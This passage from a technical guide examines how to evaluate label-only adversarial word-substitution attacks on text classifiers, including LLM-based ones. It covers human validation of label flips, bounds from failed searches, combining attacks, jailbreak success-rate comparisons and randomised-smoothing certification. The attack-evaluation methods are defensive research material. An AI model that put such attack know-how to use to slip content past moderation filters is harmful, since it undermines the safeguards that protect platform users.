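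*LBA* has the same problem with all four parts of its quality score, because the paper also uses them to compare attacks. The competing attacks do not optimise grammar or perplexity, so they are at a disadvantage when compared on those measures.

An attack's lead in USE similarity can shrink under a different measure. On MR with 50 queries, LBA's texts had an average USE similarity of 0.85 and TextHoaxer's 0.79, but in the paper's separate check, GPT-4o gave the correct original label to 66.2% of LBA's texts and 66.1% of TextHoaxer's. On the other three datasets, LBA kept a lead of about two to five percentage points in this check. A text can keep its label without keeping its meaning, but neither attack had optimized for GPT-4o's label agreement.

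Filtering by similarity creates a milder form of circularity. If an attack discards every text with a similarity score below 0.85, an average of 0.90 among the remaining texts mostly reflects the filter.

### Using an independent measure

The remedy is to judge the final texts with a measure that played no part in the search, after calibrating it on human judgements. TextAttack's *On Quality of Generated Adversarial Examples and How to Set Attack Contraints* likewise recommends thresholds derived from human evaluation. A tester could proceed as follows:

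1. Collect pairs of original and altered texts from the service's own domain, including hard pairs such as negations and swapped names.
2. Ask several people whether the changes preserve the meaning.
3. Choose the threshold using half of the pairs.
4. Measure its errors on the other half, then apply it to the attack's final texts.

The wording of the question in the second step affects the answers. Morris and colleagues warn that people tend to call two sentences "similar" if they share many words, even when their meanings differ, so they recommend asking explicitly about meaning.

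The tester should report the error rate along with the threshold. If 60 of the held-out pairs pass the threshold and people judge that the meaning changed in nine of them, the error rate is 15%. With so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 26%.

Calibration cannot remove disagreement among the raters. In Morris and colleagues' first set of ratings, an average of only 5.09 out of ten raters chose the most common of the five answers, and this rose to 5.6 at the 0.98 threshold. Their standard also applies to average ratings, so a set of texts can average 4 and still include some that nearly everyone would reject.

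Even a different model may not be independent, because two encoders trained on similar data can share blind spots, as Chiang and Lee's results suggest. They recommend stress-testing the measure on the odd sentences that attacks produce, such as "a grates, lanky flick", because calibration on ordinary prose may not carry over to them. The measure also loses its independence once a tester uses it to choose between attacks or tune their settings, even if no attack queries it. When a finding rests on only a few texts, it is simpler to have people read them all.

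## When a changed label is a classifier error

A changed label proves a classifier error only if the original label is still correct for the altered text. Similarity scores give only indirect evidence of this. Many papers also require fluent wording or a change that readers do not notice, and some use the word "imperceptible" for all these conditions.

### Four separate properties

Two texts have the same meaning if they make the same claims. They have the same correct label if the classifier's own rules put them in the same category. Wording is natural if it is correct and idiomatic. A change goes unnoticed if a reader who sees only the altered text does not suspect a change.

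| Classifier | Change | Same meaning | Same correct label | Natural wording | Unnoticed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swearing filter | "The soup was crap" → "The soup was awful" | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sentiment | "The pizza was awful" → "The pasta was awful" | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sentiment | "top notch" service → "top buttocks" service | No | Yes | No | No |
| Sentiment | "graced with" → "gaced with" | Yes | Yes | No | Probably |
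| Sentiment | "in the eye of the beholder" → "in the eye of the observer" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The "top buttocks" swap comes from *LBA*, where it helped change LLaMA 2's label for a restaurant review from positive to negative. "Gaced" comes from Tonni and colleagues, who suggest that a reader might take it for an ordinary typo. The other examples are invented. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) use "naturalness" to mean the impression that a person wrote the text. A text can give that impression even if it contains a misspelt word.

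A text can keep its label and still be hard to follow. GPT-4o gave 87.4% of LBA's altered news texts their correct label, but when asked whether it fully understood them, it answered yes for only 15.5%.

The correct label also depends on the task. In *LBA*'s examples, LeapAttack replaced "mexican" in the same restaurant review with an ethnic slur. The review still recommends the restaurant, so a sentiment classifier should label it positive, but a harassment filter would be correct to remove the new version.

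A spam filter's changed label is an error only if the altered message is still spam, even if the offer changes. Only some spam, such as phishing, also needs natural wording. A harassment filter should catch abuse even when it is clumsily worded. Preserving meaning matters more for harassment than for spam, because changing whom the message attacks can change whether the rules forbid it.

If swapping a word changes a sentiment classifier's label but not the correct label, the classifier has made an error. The error matters more when the wording is natural, because a company that sorts customer reviews mainly wants to know about mistakes on texts that customers might write. Nobody in that setting is trying to deceive a reader, so it matters little whether someone could spot the swapped word.

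### From a flip to an error

The inference from a label flip to a classifier error has three premises:

1. The classifier's label for the original text was correct.
2. The alteration left the correct label unchanged.
3. The classifier gave the altered text a different label.

If all three hold, the new label is wrong. The wording does not need to be natural, and the change does not need to go unnoticed, so the "top buttocks" review can prove an error even though no diner would have written it.

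The tester can see from the log whether the predicted label changed, although testing a language model requires repeated submissions to rule out random variation. The tester can be less sure that the original label was correct, because researchers usually rely on the dataset's labels, which can be wrong or debatable. Maheshwary and colleagues print an example in which HLBB replaces "necessarily" with "definitely" in "It's weird, wonderful, and not necessarily for kids", and BERT's label changes from negative to positive. The original sentence already reads like praise, so the new label seems more accurate than the old one.

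The weakest premise in calling a changed label a classifier error is usually that the alteration left the correct label unchanged. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) warns that an attack defeats its purpose if it changes the "should-be" output along with the prediction, and adds that few of the works it reviewed considered this.

An attack can change a text's correct label as well as the classifier's prediction. If there are only two labels and the original prediction was right, the new one is right too. With more labels, the new prediction can still be wrong. Suppose an attack changes a story about a football club's results into one about its finances, and the classifier moves it from "sport" to "science". The classifier has made an error, but on a different story, so the changed prediction is little evidence of how robust the classifier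 is to rewording. An altered text can also be too garbled to have a correct label.

Searching for changed predictions misses the opposite error, in which the correct label changes but the prediction does not. *Generating Content-Preserving and Semantics-Flipping Adversarial Text* (2022) studies attacks that target this error by reversing a text's meaning while keeping most of its content. A classifier that ignored the word "not" might do well on a synonym test but badly against these attacks.

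### What judges found

Maheshwary and colleagues asked people to classify a random 25% of HLBB's altered texts from two datasets, with the correct labels hidden. The judges gave the original label to 96% of the IMDB reviews and 92% of the SNLI sentence pairs. The paper does not state how many judges took part.

*LBA* reports much lower figures. Ten volunteers labeled the sentiment of texts produced by applying each of five label-only attacks to 50 originals from each of two datasets. The query budget was 100 for short film reviews (MR) and 700 for long ones (IMDB). In the table, "same label" is the volunteers' average accuracy, and "words changed" comes from the paper's main experiment, which used the same budgets.

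| Attack | MR, words changed | MR, same label | IMDB, words changed | IMDB, same label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLBB | 27.2% | 62.8% | 19.9% | 64.4% |
| TextHoaxer | 16.9% | 66.0% | 10.0% | 88.6% |
| LeapAttack | 17.0% | 67.5% | 10.9% | 86.9% |
| HQA-Attack | 16.2% | 65.2% | 14.0% | 88.3% |
| LBA | 12.4% | 70.4% | 3.9% | 90.6% |

The two studies' results therefore differ by about 32 percentage points on HLBB's IMDB reviews. The difference in query budgets probably explains much of this gap. The original experiment limited changes to 25% of the words and seems to have used far more queries, so its judges saw reviews with only 3.1% of the words changed on average.

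Text length probably matters too, since a long review usually contains several signs of the writer's opinion, while a 20-word review may depend on a single word. But short texts do not always lose their label. SNLI has the shortest texts, and judges confirmed 92% of them.

The samples also differ in size. If Maheshwary and colleagues sampled from the attack on BERT, their quarter of the flips is more than 200 texts per dataset, compared with 50 in *LBA*. With 50 texts, the margin of error at 95% confidence can be as large as 13 percentage points. The comparison between the five attacks is somewhat more reliable than the individual percentages because all five started from the same originals.

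In a larger study with controls, Dyrmishi and colleagues surveyed 378 people on film and business reviews of up to 50 words. The study used nine attacks, none of them among the five in the table. Each participant labelled five altered and five unaltered texts and never saw two versions of the same text. Participants gave the correct label to 71.9% of the altered texts and 88.8% of the unaltered ones. Since they also made errors on unaltered texts, some of the errors on altered texts come from the participants or the dataset labels.

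The share of texts that kept their label ranged from 55.4% for BAE and CLARE to 87.5% for IGA, a genetic attack. For four of the nine attacks, the share did not differ significantly from that for unaltered texts. BAE and CLARE choose replacements with a language model that predicts which words fit the context. In "The film was ___", both "wonderful" and "terrible" fit, so the new sentence can be fluent and have the opposite label. Participants suspected that a computer had altered 50.6% of BAE's texts and 61.5% of TextFooler's, but TextFooler's texts kept their label far more often (85.9%).

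Changing fewer words did not reliably preserve the label. Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between the share of changed words and the share of correct labels. *LBA* reports that, on short reviews, its method changed less than half as many words as HLBB, but its share of preserved labels was only 7.6 percentage points higher.

### Correcting the success rate

Multiplying the attack success rate by the validity rate, the share of flips that judges confirm as keeping the correct label, estimates how many of the attacked texts led to a real error:

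confirmed error rate = attack success rate × validity rate

With 100 queries per short review, LBA had a success rate of 93.57% against BERT. If the volunteers' 70.4% is the validity rate, the confirmed error rate is 0.9357 × 0.704, or about 66%. On IMDB, all five attacks had a success rate of 88.8%, but the same calculation gives confirmed error rates of 57% for HLBB and 80% for LBA.

These results are only illustrative, because the sample is small and *LBA* reports the judges' average accuracy, which can differ from the share of texts whose original label a majority would confirm. With ten judges and an average accuracy of 70%, a majority would confirm the original label of every text if seven judges chose it each time, but of only 70% of the texts if the judges were always unanimous.

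Judges also make mistakes on unaltered texts. With two labels, a judge can match the original label either by correctly labelling a valid text or by wrongly labelling an invalid one. If v is the true validity rate and a is the judges' accuracy, the share r of matching labels should be

r = va + (1 − v)(1 − a)

which gives

v = (r + a − 1) / (2a − 1)

*LBA* did not have its volunteers label unaltered reviews, so a is unknown. If a is 88.8%, the figure from Dyrmishi and colleagues, then v = (0.704 + 0.888 − 1) / 0.776 = 0.76, and the confirmed error rate rises from 66% to 71%. Accuracy may well be lower on altered texts, since participants in that study rated them as less clear. If a were only 80%, v would be 84%. The raw figure of 66% could therefore be too low, but measuring by how much would require the same judges to label unaltered controls.

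*LBA* reports controls for its separate check with GPT-4o, which used texts from the smallest query budgets. GPT-4o labelled 91.5% of the unaltered short reviews correctly, compared with 66.2% of the versions altered by LBA. Accuracy fell from 89.4% to 87.4% on news texts and from 98.4% to 94.7% on Yelp reviews. Without the controls, a reader would see only that accuracy was lower on the altered news texts than on the altered Yelp reviews, and not that the alterations reduced it less on news (by 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.7).

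### Hard cases that passed an automatic check

In *OASIS*, Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026) run several label-only attacks in turn on the same text until one of them flips the label and passes a quality check. The check allows at most 10% of the words to change and requires a similarity score of at least 0.9. The paper prints some of the accepted texts, which are altered sentences from film reviews, without the originals.

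One altered review begins "coldly are now two signs that" and then complains that the director's first film used up all he had to give. The original almost certainly began with "There". The change makes the opening ungrammatical but leaves the complaint intact, so if the dataset labels the original negative, a classifier that switches to positive has made an error.

Another accepted text reads "warmly found in its ability to spoof both black and white stereotypes equally". The label flipped with "warmly" but not with "smoothly" or "gently" in the same position. "Warmly" expresses approval, so the classifier may be responding to a sentiment that the attack added. We would need the original text to tell whether the fragment deserved the other label before the change.

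A third text begins with "roughly", then names another film and calls it "much funnier". An earlier attempt used "harshly" and left the label unchanged. A reader who knows the sentence is from a review of a different film may read it as criticism by comparison. Without that context it reads like praise, and judges could disagree about the original for the same reason.

All three sentences are well within the limit on changed words, because one changed word is about 4% to 8% of each. A person can see the problems in a few seconds, although deciding on the correct label may take longer.

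### Must the change go unnoticed?

*Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) requires an adversarial change to be hard for humans to notice. *LBA* also includes imperceptibility in its definition of adversarial texts, and gives the "top buttocks" review as an example of good quality.

The requirement that changes be imperceptible comes from work on images, where an attack can change pixels too slightly for anyone to see. With text, a reader who has both versions can nearly always find the changed word. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) therefore distinguishes visual imperceptibility, where the text looks almost the same, from semantic imperceptibility, where the text keeps its meaning.

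Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, reject the requirement that changes be imperceptible. As Tonni and colleagues summarise the argument, someone who wants to get an insult past a content filter only needs readers to understand it. Tonni and colleagues accept that changes need not be invisible, but note that some attacks would fail if readers became suspicious. For example, people would dismiss a fake review that seemed computer-written.

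Studies disagree on how suspicious altered texts look. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, participants thought that a computer had altered 60.3% of the altered texts and 21.4% of the unaltered ones. Tonni and colleagues used a five-point scale, on which 4 and 5 meant "probably" or "very confident" that a computer had altered the sentence. Of the altered sentences, 27% received a 4 or 5, compared with 17% of the originals. If every score above 1 counts as suspicion, the figures rise to 71% and 61%. The percentages therefore depend heavily on the cut-off, but the gap between altered and original sentences is ten points in both cases.

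Differences in the attacks and in the choice of texts may explain part of the disagreement. Dyrmishi and colleagues chose texts with different shares of changed words, up to 40%, and suspicion rose with the number of changes. Attacks may normally produce fewer heavily altered texts than this sample contained.

Much of the dispute is about which attacks would work on people. That is relevant to the harm an error could cause, but it doesn't determine whether a flipped prediction is an error. Dyrmishi and colleagues write that invalid and unnatural texts can both still make a classifier fail. This is right for unnatural texts, but in a task with two labels, if an edit changes the text's correct label, a classifier that flips its prediction is correct. An auditor should always check the correct label, and should also test whether the text seems natural or suspicious if the requirement concerns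 texts that must convince a reader.

### A judging procedure

The following procedure adapts the designs of Dyrmishi and colleagues and Tonni and colleagues to an audit of label flips:

1. Draw a random sample of the flips, or use all of them if there are few. At a validity rate near 70%, 200 texts give a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.
2. Mix in a similar number of unaltered texts that the classifier labelled correctly. No rater should see two versions of the same text.
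3. Give at least three raters the service's written labelling rules. Hide the original text, the predicted label and the name of the attack.
4. Ask each rater for the correct label, with "unclear" as an option.
5. After collecting all the labels, show each altered text beside its original and ask whether the meaning changed. Ask about suspicion earlier, while raters still see each text alone.
6. Report the numbers of confirmed, rejected and unclear flips, the raters' accuracy on the unaltered texts, and their agreement.

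Before the first rating, the tester should decide how many raters must choose the original label to confirm that a flip is a classifier error. A few texts with obvious answers help identify raters who are not paying attention, and the tester should leave these texts out of the results.

Raters should not see the original label, because they may repeat it. They also should not learn what share of the texts is altered. When Tonni and colleagues told a separate group that most sentences were altered, that group gave unaltered sentences an average suspicion score of 2.42, compared with 2.05 in the main study. Raters' language ability may matter less when they choose a label. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that it affected how well people detected altered texts, but not which sentiment label they chose.

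The "unclear" option keeps raters from guessing when a text no longer makes sense. If they confirm 70 of 100 flips, reject 18 and find 12 unclear, the validity rate is 70%. Leaving out the unclear texts would raise it to about 80%. The lower figure is the safer basis for a claim about classifier errors, because nobody has established a correct label for the 12 unclear texts.

Percentage agreement can look better than it is when most texts deserve the same label. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

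κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement between two raters and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two raters of harassing comments agree on 85% of them, and each chooses "removed" 80% of the time and "allowed" otherwise. By chance alone they would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, so kappa is 0.17 / 0.32, or 0.53. For three or more raters, Krippendorff's alpha serves the same purpose. If agreement is also low on the unaltered texts, the labelling rules may be too vague to show whether the classifier broke them.

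## What successful and failed attacks establish

One valid adversarial example disproves a claim that the classifier never makes a particular kind of error. If the operator of the moderation service states that swapping synonyms cannot get an abusive comment through, one confirmed counterexample refutes the statement, even if the attack failed on every other comment. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this use of adversarial testing an "existence proof". It doesn't require a success rate, and anyone with access to the service can check it by submitting the original comment and the altered one.

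### Lower and upper bounds

A success rate gives a lower bound on vulnerability once people have confirmed the flips. In the invented moderation test, readers confirmed adversarial examples for 60 of the 90 comments, so at least 67% of those comments have one within the allowed changes. The true share could be up to 100%, because the attack may have missed some. The unconfirmed rate of 80% is not a lower bound, because the readers rejected 12 of the 72 flips.

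If the tester drew the comments at random from the service's traffic, the result also supports a claim about other comments that the service labels correctly. Sampling error weakens that claim, and its one-sided 95% lower limit is about 58%.

A lower bound on the share of vulnerable texts also holds under looser limits on word changes, but not necessarily under stricter ones. Any text with at most 10% of its words changed also meets a 25% limit, so if an attack succeeds on half the texts under the 10% limit, at least half are vulnerable under the 25% limit. An attack that needed to change 25% of a text's words doesn't show whether that text is vulnerable under the 10% limit.

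The closest adversarial example found gives an upper bound on the smallest change that causes an error. The search on the invented film review ended with two changed words, so the smallest such change is at most two words, and one might be enough. *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (2020) pairs this upper bound with a lower bound, a distance within which provably no change alters the label.

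For very small changes, a tester can establish the lower bound with labels alone by trying every possibility. If each of the 15 words in the film review has 50 synonyms, there are 750 versions with one changed word. If none flips the label, the smallest change is exactly two words. But there are 262,500 versions with two changed words and almost 57 million with three.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, ran such exhaustive checks on 200 texts from each of three datasets, with only five synonyms per word. The table gives the share of texts for which no combination of replacements changed BERT's label.

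| Dataset | 1 word | Up to 2 words | Up to 3 words | Up to 4 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (short film reviews) | 80.0% | 60.0% | 43.5% | 32.5% |
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 87.3% | 74.1% | 61.5% | – |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 28.6% | 12.0% | 7.6% | 6.4% |

These guarantees apply to the classifier itself, but only for the synonyms on the list, so a sixth synonym could still flip the label. Certification is also slow. Certifying one IMDB review against three replacements took an average of 6,448 seconds, or about 1.8 hours, and the paper gives no IMDB results for four replacements.

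### Why a failed search proves little

An attack tries only a tiny fraction of the inputs its rules allow. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) calculates that a typical IMDB review has 10³¹ possible versions under its substitution rules, and one review has 10²⁷¹. A search limited to 1,000 submissions can therefore miss an adversarial example that exists if it picks its candidates badly.

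The exhaustive checks show how often attacks miss word changes that would flip the label. On the short film reviews, Yang and colleagues found that replacing up to three words could flip BERT's label on 56.5% of the sampled texts. TextFooler used the same synonyms and could change up to 25% of the words, but it succeeded on only 33.8%, even though it also used the classifier's scores. The two figures come from different samples, and three words exceed the 25% limit in very short reviews, but these differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

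An attack can flip the label and still fail if the altered text doesn't pass a quality check. For one film review that Chen and colleagues tested, HQA-Attack produced a text beginning "harmoniously speaking", which changed the label but failed the check. Another attack's version, beginning "smoothly speaking", passed. A test record should therefore distinguish texts whose label never changed from those whose label changed only in versions that failed the check.

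A bug in the attack program can also make a classifier look robust. An adversarial example is easy to check once found, as Yang and colleagues point out, but when the program finds none, it is hard to tell whether none exist or the program has a bug. Running the same program on a classifier with known weaknesses would reveal many such bugs.

### No successes in 500 texts

Suppose an attack fails on all 500 texts in a random sample. If its true success rate on texts of this kind were p, the probability of 500 failures would be (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the one-sided 95% upper limit:

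p = 1 − 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 0.6%

Dividing three by the number of texts gives nearly the same answer. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the tester would need about 3,000 texts without a successful attack.

The 0.6% is an upper limit on how often this attack, with these settings and this budget, would succeed on similar texts, not on the share of texts that have adversarial examples. For example, all 500 texts could have adversarial examples, with only one in a million allowed versions of each text flipping the label. An attack that tried 1,000 random versions of each text would then make 500,000 attempts, with about a 61% chance that all of them fail.

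The calculation also assumes that the texts are independent. If the 500 comments come from 20 users who each repeat the same insult, they contain much less information than 500 unrelated comments. Even the narrow claim may not be reassuring on a large platform, because 0.6% of a million comments is 6,000.

### Running several attacks on the same texts

In the OASIS experiments, Chen and colleagues measured how much one attack finds that another misses. They allowed 1,000 queries per text, with at most 10% of words changed and a similarity of at least 0.9. They looked for the best sequence of three attacks from a set of seven. Each attack starts from the original text and can use only the queries left over from the earlier attacks.

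A genetic search chose the sequence of attacks on 100 short film reviews with BERT, favouring high success rates and few changed words. It selected HQA-Attack, then VIWHard, then TextHacker. With a population of 30 over ten rounds, the search could have taken more evaluations than trying all 210 possible sequences. VIWHard uses its own model to estimate which words matter and a language model to generate replacements.

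The table compares this sequence of attacks with each of its attacks run alone. Of the seven single attacks, HQA-Attack had the highest success rate in every row, though it tied with LeapAttack in the first. WordCNN is a small convolutional network, DistilBERT is a compact version of BERT, and SST-2 contains short film reviews.

| Classifier and dataset | HQA-Attack | VIWHard | TextHacker | Sequence |
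|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordCNN, SST-2 | 36.5% | 32.9% | 22.4% | 52.3% |
| WordCNN, Yelp | 81.4% | 18.6% | 65.1% | 85.2% |
| DistilBERT, SST-2 | 43.8% | 25.8% | 15.1% | 44.8% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5, SST-2 | 37.5% | 17.7% | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5, Yahoo | 55.8% | 20.7% | 23.3% | 56.5% |

A tester who ran only VIWHard against WordCNN on Yelp would have seen it fail on 81.4% of the reviews. HQA-Attack succeeded on 81.4% of all the reviews, so it must have flipped the label on at least 77% of those where VIWHard failed.

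How much a second attack adds depends on the overlap between the sets of texts on which each succeeds. For two attacks A and B, the number of texts that at least one of them flips is

|A ∪ B| = |A| + |B| − |A ∩ B|

The three success rates in the first row add up to 91.8%, the share of texts the attacks would have flipped together if each had succeeded on different texts. If HQA-Attack had flipped every text that the others could flip, the combined share would have been 36.5%. The sequence flipped 52.3%, so the later attacks helped, but there was also a lot of overlap. This comparison is only approximate because the later attacks had fewer queries in the sequence than they had alone. The gain was unusually large here; with DistilBERT on the same dataset, it was one percentage point.

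The strongest individual attacks may not make the best combination, because they may all succeed on the same easy texts. Chen and colleagues also ran HQA-Attack, TextHoaxer and SSPAttack, the three attacks that had done best individually on the 100 selection texts. These attacks succeeded on many of the same texts, and together they reached 40.1% against fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on SST-2, compared with 42.0% for the chosen sequence.

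In the same comparison on Yahoo, the sequence of the three strongest attacks scores 49.5%, while HQA-Attack alone scores 55.8%. These figures seem inconsistent. HQA-Attack runs first in that sequence with the full budget, so under the paper's rules the sequence should succeed wherever HQA-Attack does. If both tests used about 1,000 texts, random variation is unlikely to explain the 6.3-point gap. The tests may have used different samples or divided the budget differently, or one of the figures may be wrong. Until someone explains the gap, the chosen sequence's reported seven-point advantage over the sequence of the three strongest attacks is doubtful. Its advantage over HQA-Attack alone is 0.7 points.

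The order of attacks matters when they share a query budget. VIWHard followed by HQA-Attack reached only 27.3% on Yahoo, perhaps because VIWHard left HQA-Attack too few queries. An auditor can avoid this by giving each attack its own budget, counting the texts that at least one attack flipped, and reporting the total number of queries.

The overlap between attacks also gives a rough estimate of how many vulnerable texts they all missed. Suppose attack A flips 40 of 100 texts, attack B flips 30, and 20 texts are flipped by both. A then flips two thirds of the texts that B flips. If A also flips two thirds of all vulnerable texts, about 60 texts are vulnerable, 10 more than the two attacks found together. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate animal populations from repeated captures. Here the estimate is probably too low, because texts that are easy for one attack tend to be easy for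 another.

### Comparing two systems

A difference between two success rates may come from the tests rather than the systems. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, comparing two rates is meaningful only if both estimate the same kind of quantity and do so accurately. Their examples are jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to comply with a harmful request, but the same conditions apply to classifiers.

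One case that Chouldechova and colleagues discuss violates the first condition. A published comparison reported success rates of 89% for one jailbreak method and 31% for another. The first method generated 392 responses per request and submitted the most promising to the judge, while the second had only one response. If each response has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues liken judging the methods this way to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

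A classifier that runs on a language model can vary at random in how it labels the same text, so an attack may succeed only because it submits many times. A useful control is to resubmit the original text as many times as the attack submits altered versions. In jailbreak tests, submitting each unaltered request 50 times to one version of Llama 2 succeeded for 83% of requests. The best jailbreak in an earlier study scored 88% on that model, though that study used a different judge.

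The second condition can fail if the judges make different errors on the two systems. If α is the true success rate, the measured rate will on average be

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge accepts and FPR is the share of false ones that it also accepts. In the paper's example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. But it is more lenient with one system's outputs, so the measured rates are 46% and 60%. For a text classifier, this means having people check a sample of flips from each system and reporting the validity rates separately.

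Comparing two systems also requires testing them with the same texts, allowed changes, attacks and budget. If one system labels 95 of 100 texts correctly and the other labels 80 correctly, the attack success rate is calculated over 95 texts for the first and 80 for the second, and the additional 15 may be borderline cases that are easy to flip. Comparing the systems only on texts that both label correctly removes this difference, but the auditor should still report how many texts each system got wrong before any attack.

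Even then, one attack may suit one system better than another. Chen and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 with instructions alone ("zero-shot") and after fine-tuning.

| Attack | SST-2, zero-shot | SST-2, fine-tuned | Yelp, zero-shot | Yelp, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LimeAttack | 47.2% | 22.9% | 38.3% | 16.2% |
| HQA-Attack | 18.5% | 37.5% | 16.1% | 61.3% |
| OASIS sequence | 48.7% | 42.0% | 40.1% | 64.2% |

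Fine-tuning made the model appear about twice as robust under LimeAttack but much more vulnerable under HQA-Attack, so an auditor with only one of these attacks could have ranked the fine-tuned and zero-shot versions either way. Both success rates are lower bounds, and a higher rate for one system does not prove that it has more adversarial examples. Under the sequence, which includes HQA-Attack but not LimeAttack, the fine-tuned model appears more robust on SST-2 and the zero-shot model appears more robust on Yelp.

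### Before and after a repair

The same conditions apply when an auditor compares one system before and after a repair, but the auditor can now match the results text by text. Suppose both versions label the same 200 texts correctly, and a fresh run of the attack flips 90 on the old version and 70 on the new one. 55 texts flip on both versions, 35 only on the old one and 15 only on the new one. If the repair had made no difference, the 50 texts that flip on only one version should split about evenly between the two. A split at least as uneven as 35 to 15 would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, so the repair very probably reduced the attack's success.

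Replaying old adversarial examples takes fewer queries than running a new attack, because each text is submitted only once. If an old example still gets the wrong label, the repair has not fixed that error. But a new version can pass the replay without being more robust. The replayed texts are only those that fooled the old version, and a developer who trains the classifier on them may fix little else. Even a different, unrepaired classifier can do well on the replay. In the HLBB experiments, texts that fooled BERT barely affected a convolutional network on IMDB.

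A new search adapts to the repaired classifier and can find errors that the repair missed or introduced. If the success rate of replayed attacks falls from 100% to 5% while a new search still succeeds on half the texts, the developer has mostly fixed the known examples. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) similarly notes that defences supported only by experiments often lack guarantees against an attacker who adapts to them.

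### Estimating error under random substitutions

A tester can also estimate how often random word substitutions change the label, and put a guaranteed margin of error on the answer. Yang and colleagues define a robustness score PR for each text as the share of all its allowed versions that get the correct label. The tester draws N versions at random, with every allowed version equally likely, submits them and calculates the share that the classifier labels correctly. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of random samples, guarantees that this estimate lies within ε of PR with probability at least 1 − δ if

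N > ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Yang and colleagues chose ε = 0.025 and δ = 0.005, which require about 4,800 samples per text, and drew 5,000 for each of 1,000 texts. Submitting all five million samples would take almost six days at ten per second. The method needs only labels, and its guarantee holds for any kind of model.

On IMDB, the paper's score-based attack fooled BERT on 89.9% of the reviews, yet 90.7% of the reviews had an estimated robustness score above 0.9 when a quarter of the words could change. Both results can be true because adversarial examples can be rare and still exist for almost every text. If all 5,000 random versions of a review keep their label, the 95% upper limit on the share of versions that would flip it is about 0.06%. For a review with 10³¹ versions, that limit still allows about 6 × 10²⁷ versions that flip the label.

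The estimate depends on how the tester draws the versions. There are far more ways to change many words than few. For a 20-word text with five synonyms per word and a limit of five changes, about 94% of the allowed versions change exactly five words, so a score from uniform sampling is weak evidence about lighter edits. A tester who cares about single-word changes should sample them separately. Real users also don't choose synonyms at random, and some random substitutions change the correct label, so the score only approximates how the classifier handles ordinary variation in wording.

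When errors are very rare, simple random sampling seldom finds any. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) describes more efficient estimators, including multilevel splitting, which approaches a rare error through a series of easier targets. Multilevel splitting usually requires a score that rises as the input gets closer to an error, so it is hard to use with label-only access.

### Certification by randomised smoothing

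Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee against every allowed substitution, including those that no attack would find. It replaces the original classifier f with a smoothed classifier, which makes many random versions of a text, submits each to f and returns the most common label. Changing a few words in the text changes only some of the random versions, so it can shift the label counts by only a limited amount.

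Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, turn this into a certificate that needs only labels. Each word has a list of synonyms that an attacker may use and a larger pool of up to 100 related words for making random versions. The certification then has four steps:

1. Make 5,000 random versions by replacing every word with a random member of its pool, which may be the word itself. Submit them all and calculate each label's share of the votes.
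2. For each word, find the synonym whose pool overlaps least with the word's own pool, and record the overlap o as a share of the pool.
3. Calculate the furthest that an attacker could move any label's share, q = 1 − (o₁ × o₂ × … × o_R), using the R words with the smallest overlaps, where R is the number of words the attacker may change.
4. Take the correct label's lead over the runner-up and subtract 2q and an allowance for sampling error. If the result is above zero, the smoothed classifier keeps the correct label under every allowed substitution.

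The fourth step subtracts q twice because an attacker might lower the correct label's share and raise the runner-up's by the same amount. The sampling allowance is

2√[(ln(1/δ) + ln|Y|) / (2n)]

where n is the number of random versions, |Y| is the number of labels and δ is the accepted risk of wrongly certifying the text. With n = 5,000, two labels and δ = 0.01, it is 0.046.

For example, suppose a negative film review gets 4,600 "negative" votes and 400 "positive" ones, a lead of 0.84. Three words have overlaps of 0.95, 0.96 and 0.98, and the rest have an overlap of 1. Then q is 0.106, and 0.84 − 0.212 − 0.046 = 0.58, which is above zero, so the review gets a certificate. If 40 words had an overlap of 0.98, q would be 0.55 and 2q would exceed 1, so even a unanimous vote could not certify the review. Long texts can still qualify because many words belong to small groups of synonyms that share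 one pool and therefore overlap completely.

Choosing the pool size involves a trade-off. The table shows results for a convolutional network on IMDB. "Certified accuracy" is the share of reviews that the smoothed classifier provably labels correctly under every allowed substitution.

| Largest pool size | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 50 | 88.5% | 77.3% |
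| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 250 | 84.8% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% |

Larger pools reduce how much an attacker's synonyms shift the vote, but they also make the random versions harder to classify. With BERT, certified accuracy reached 87.4%. On Amazon reviews, which have five labels, the convolutional network reached only 24.9%, though two earlier methods that need access to the model's internals reached just 14.0% and 12.4%. Ye and colleagues also trained their classifiers on randomly altered texts. An outside tester cannot retrain a deployed service this way, so the service's certified accuracy would probably be lower.

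Later methods certify other kinds of changes. *Text-CRS* (2023) covers four kinds of word-level edits, but it works on the model's internal numerical representations of words, so it needs more than label access. *CERT-ED* (2024) makes random versions of a text by deleting words or word parts, which a tester can do from outside the model. *CluCERT* (2025), a smoothing method for large language models, masks random words and replaces them with similar ones.

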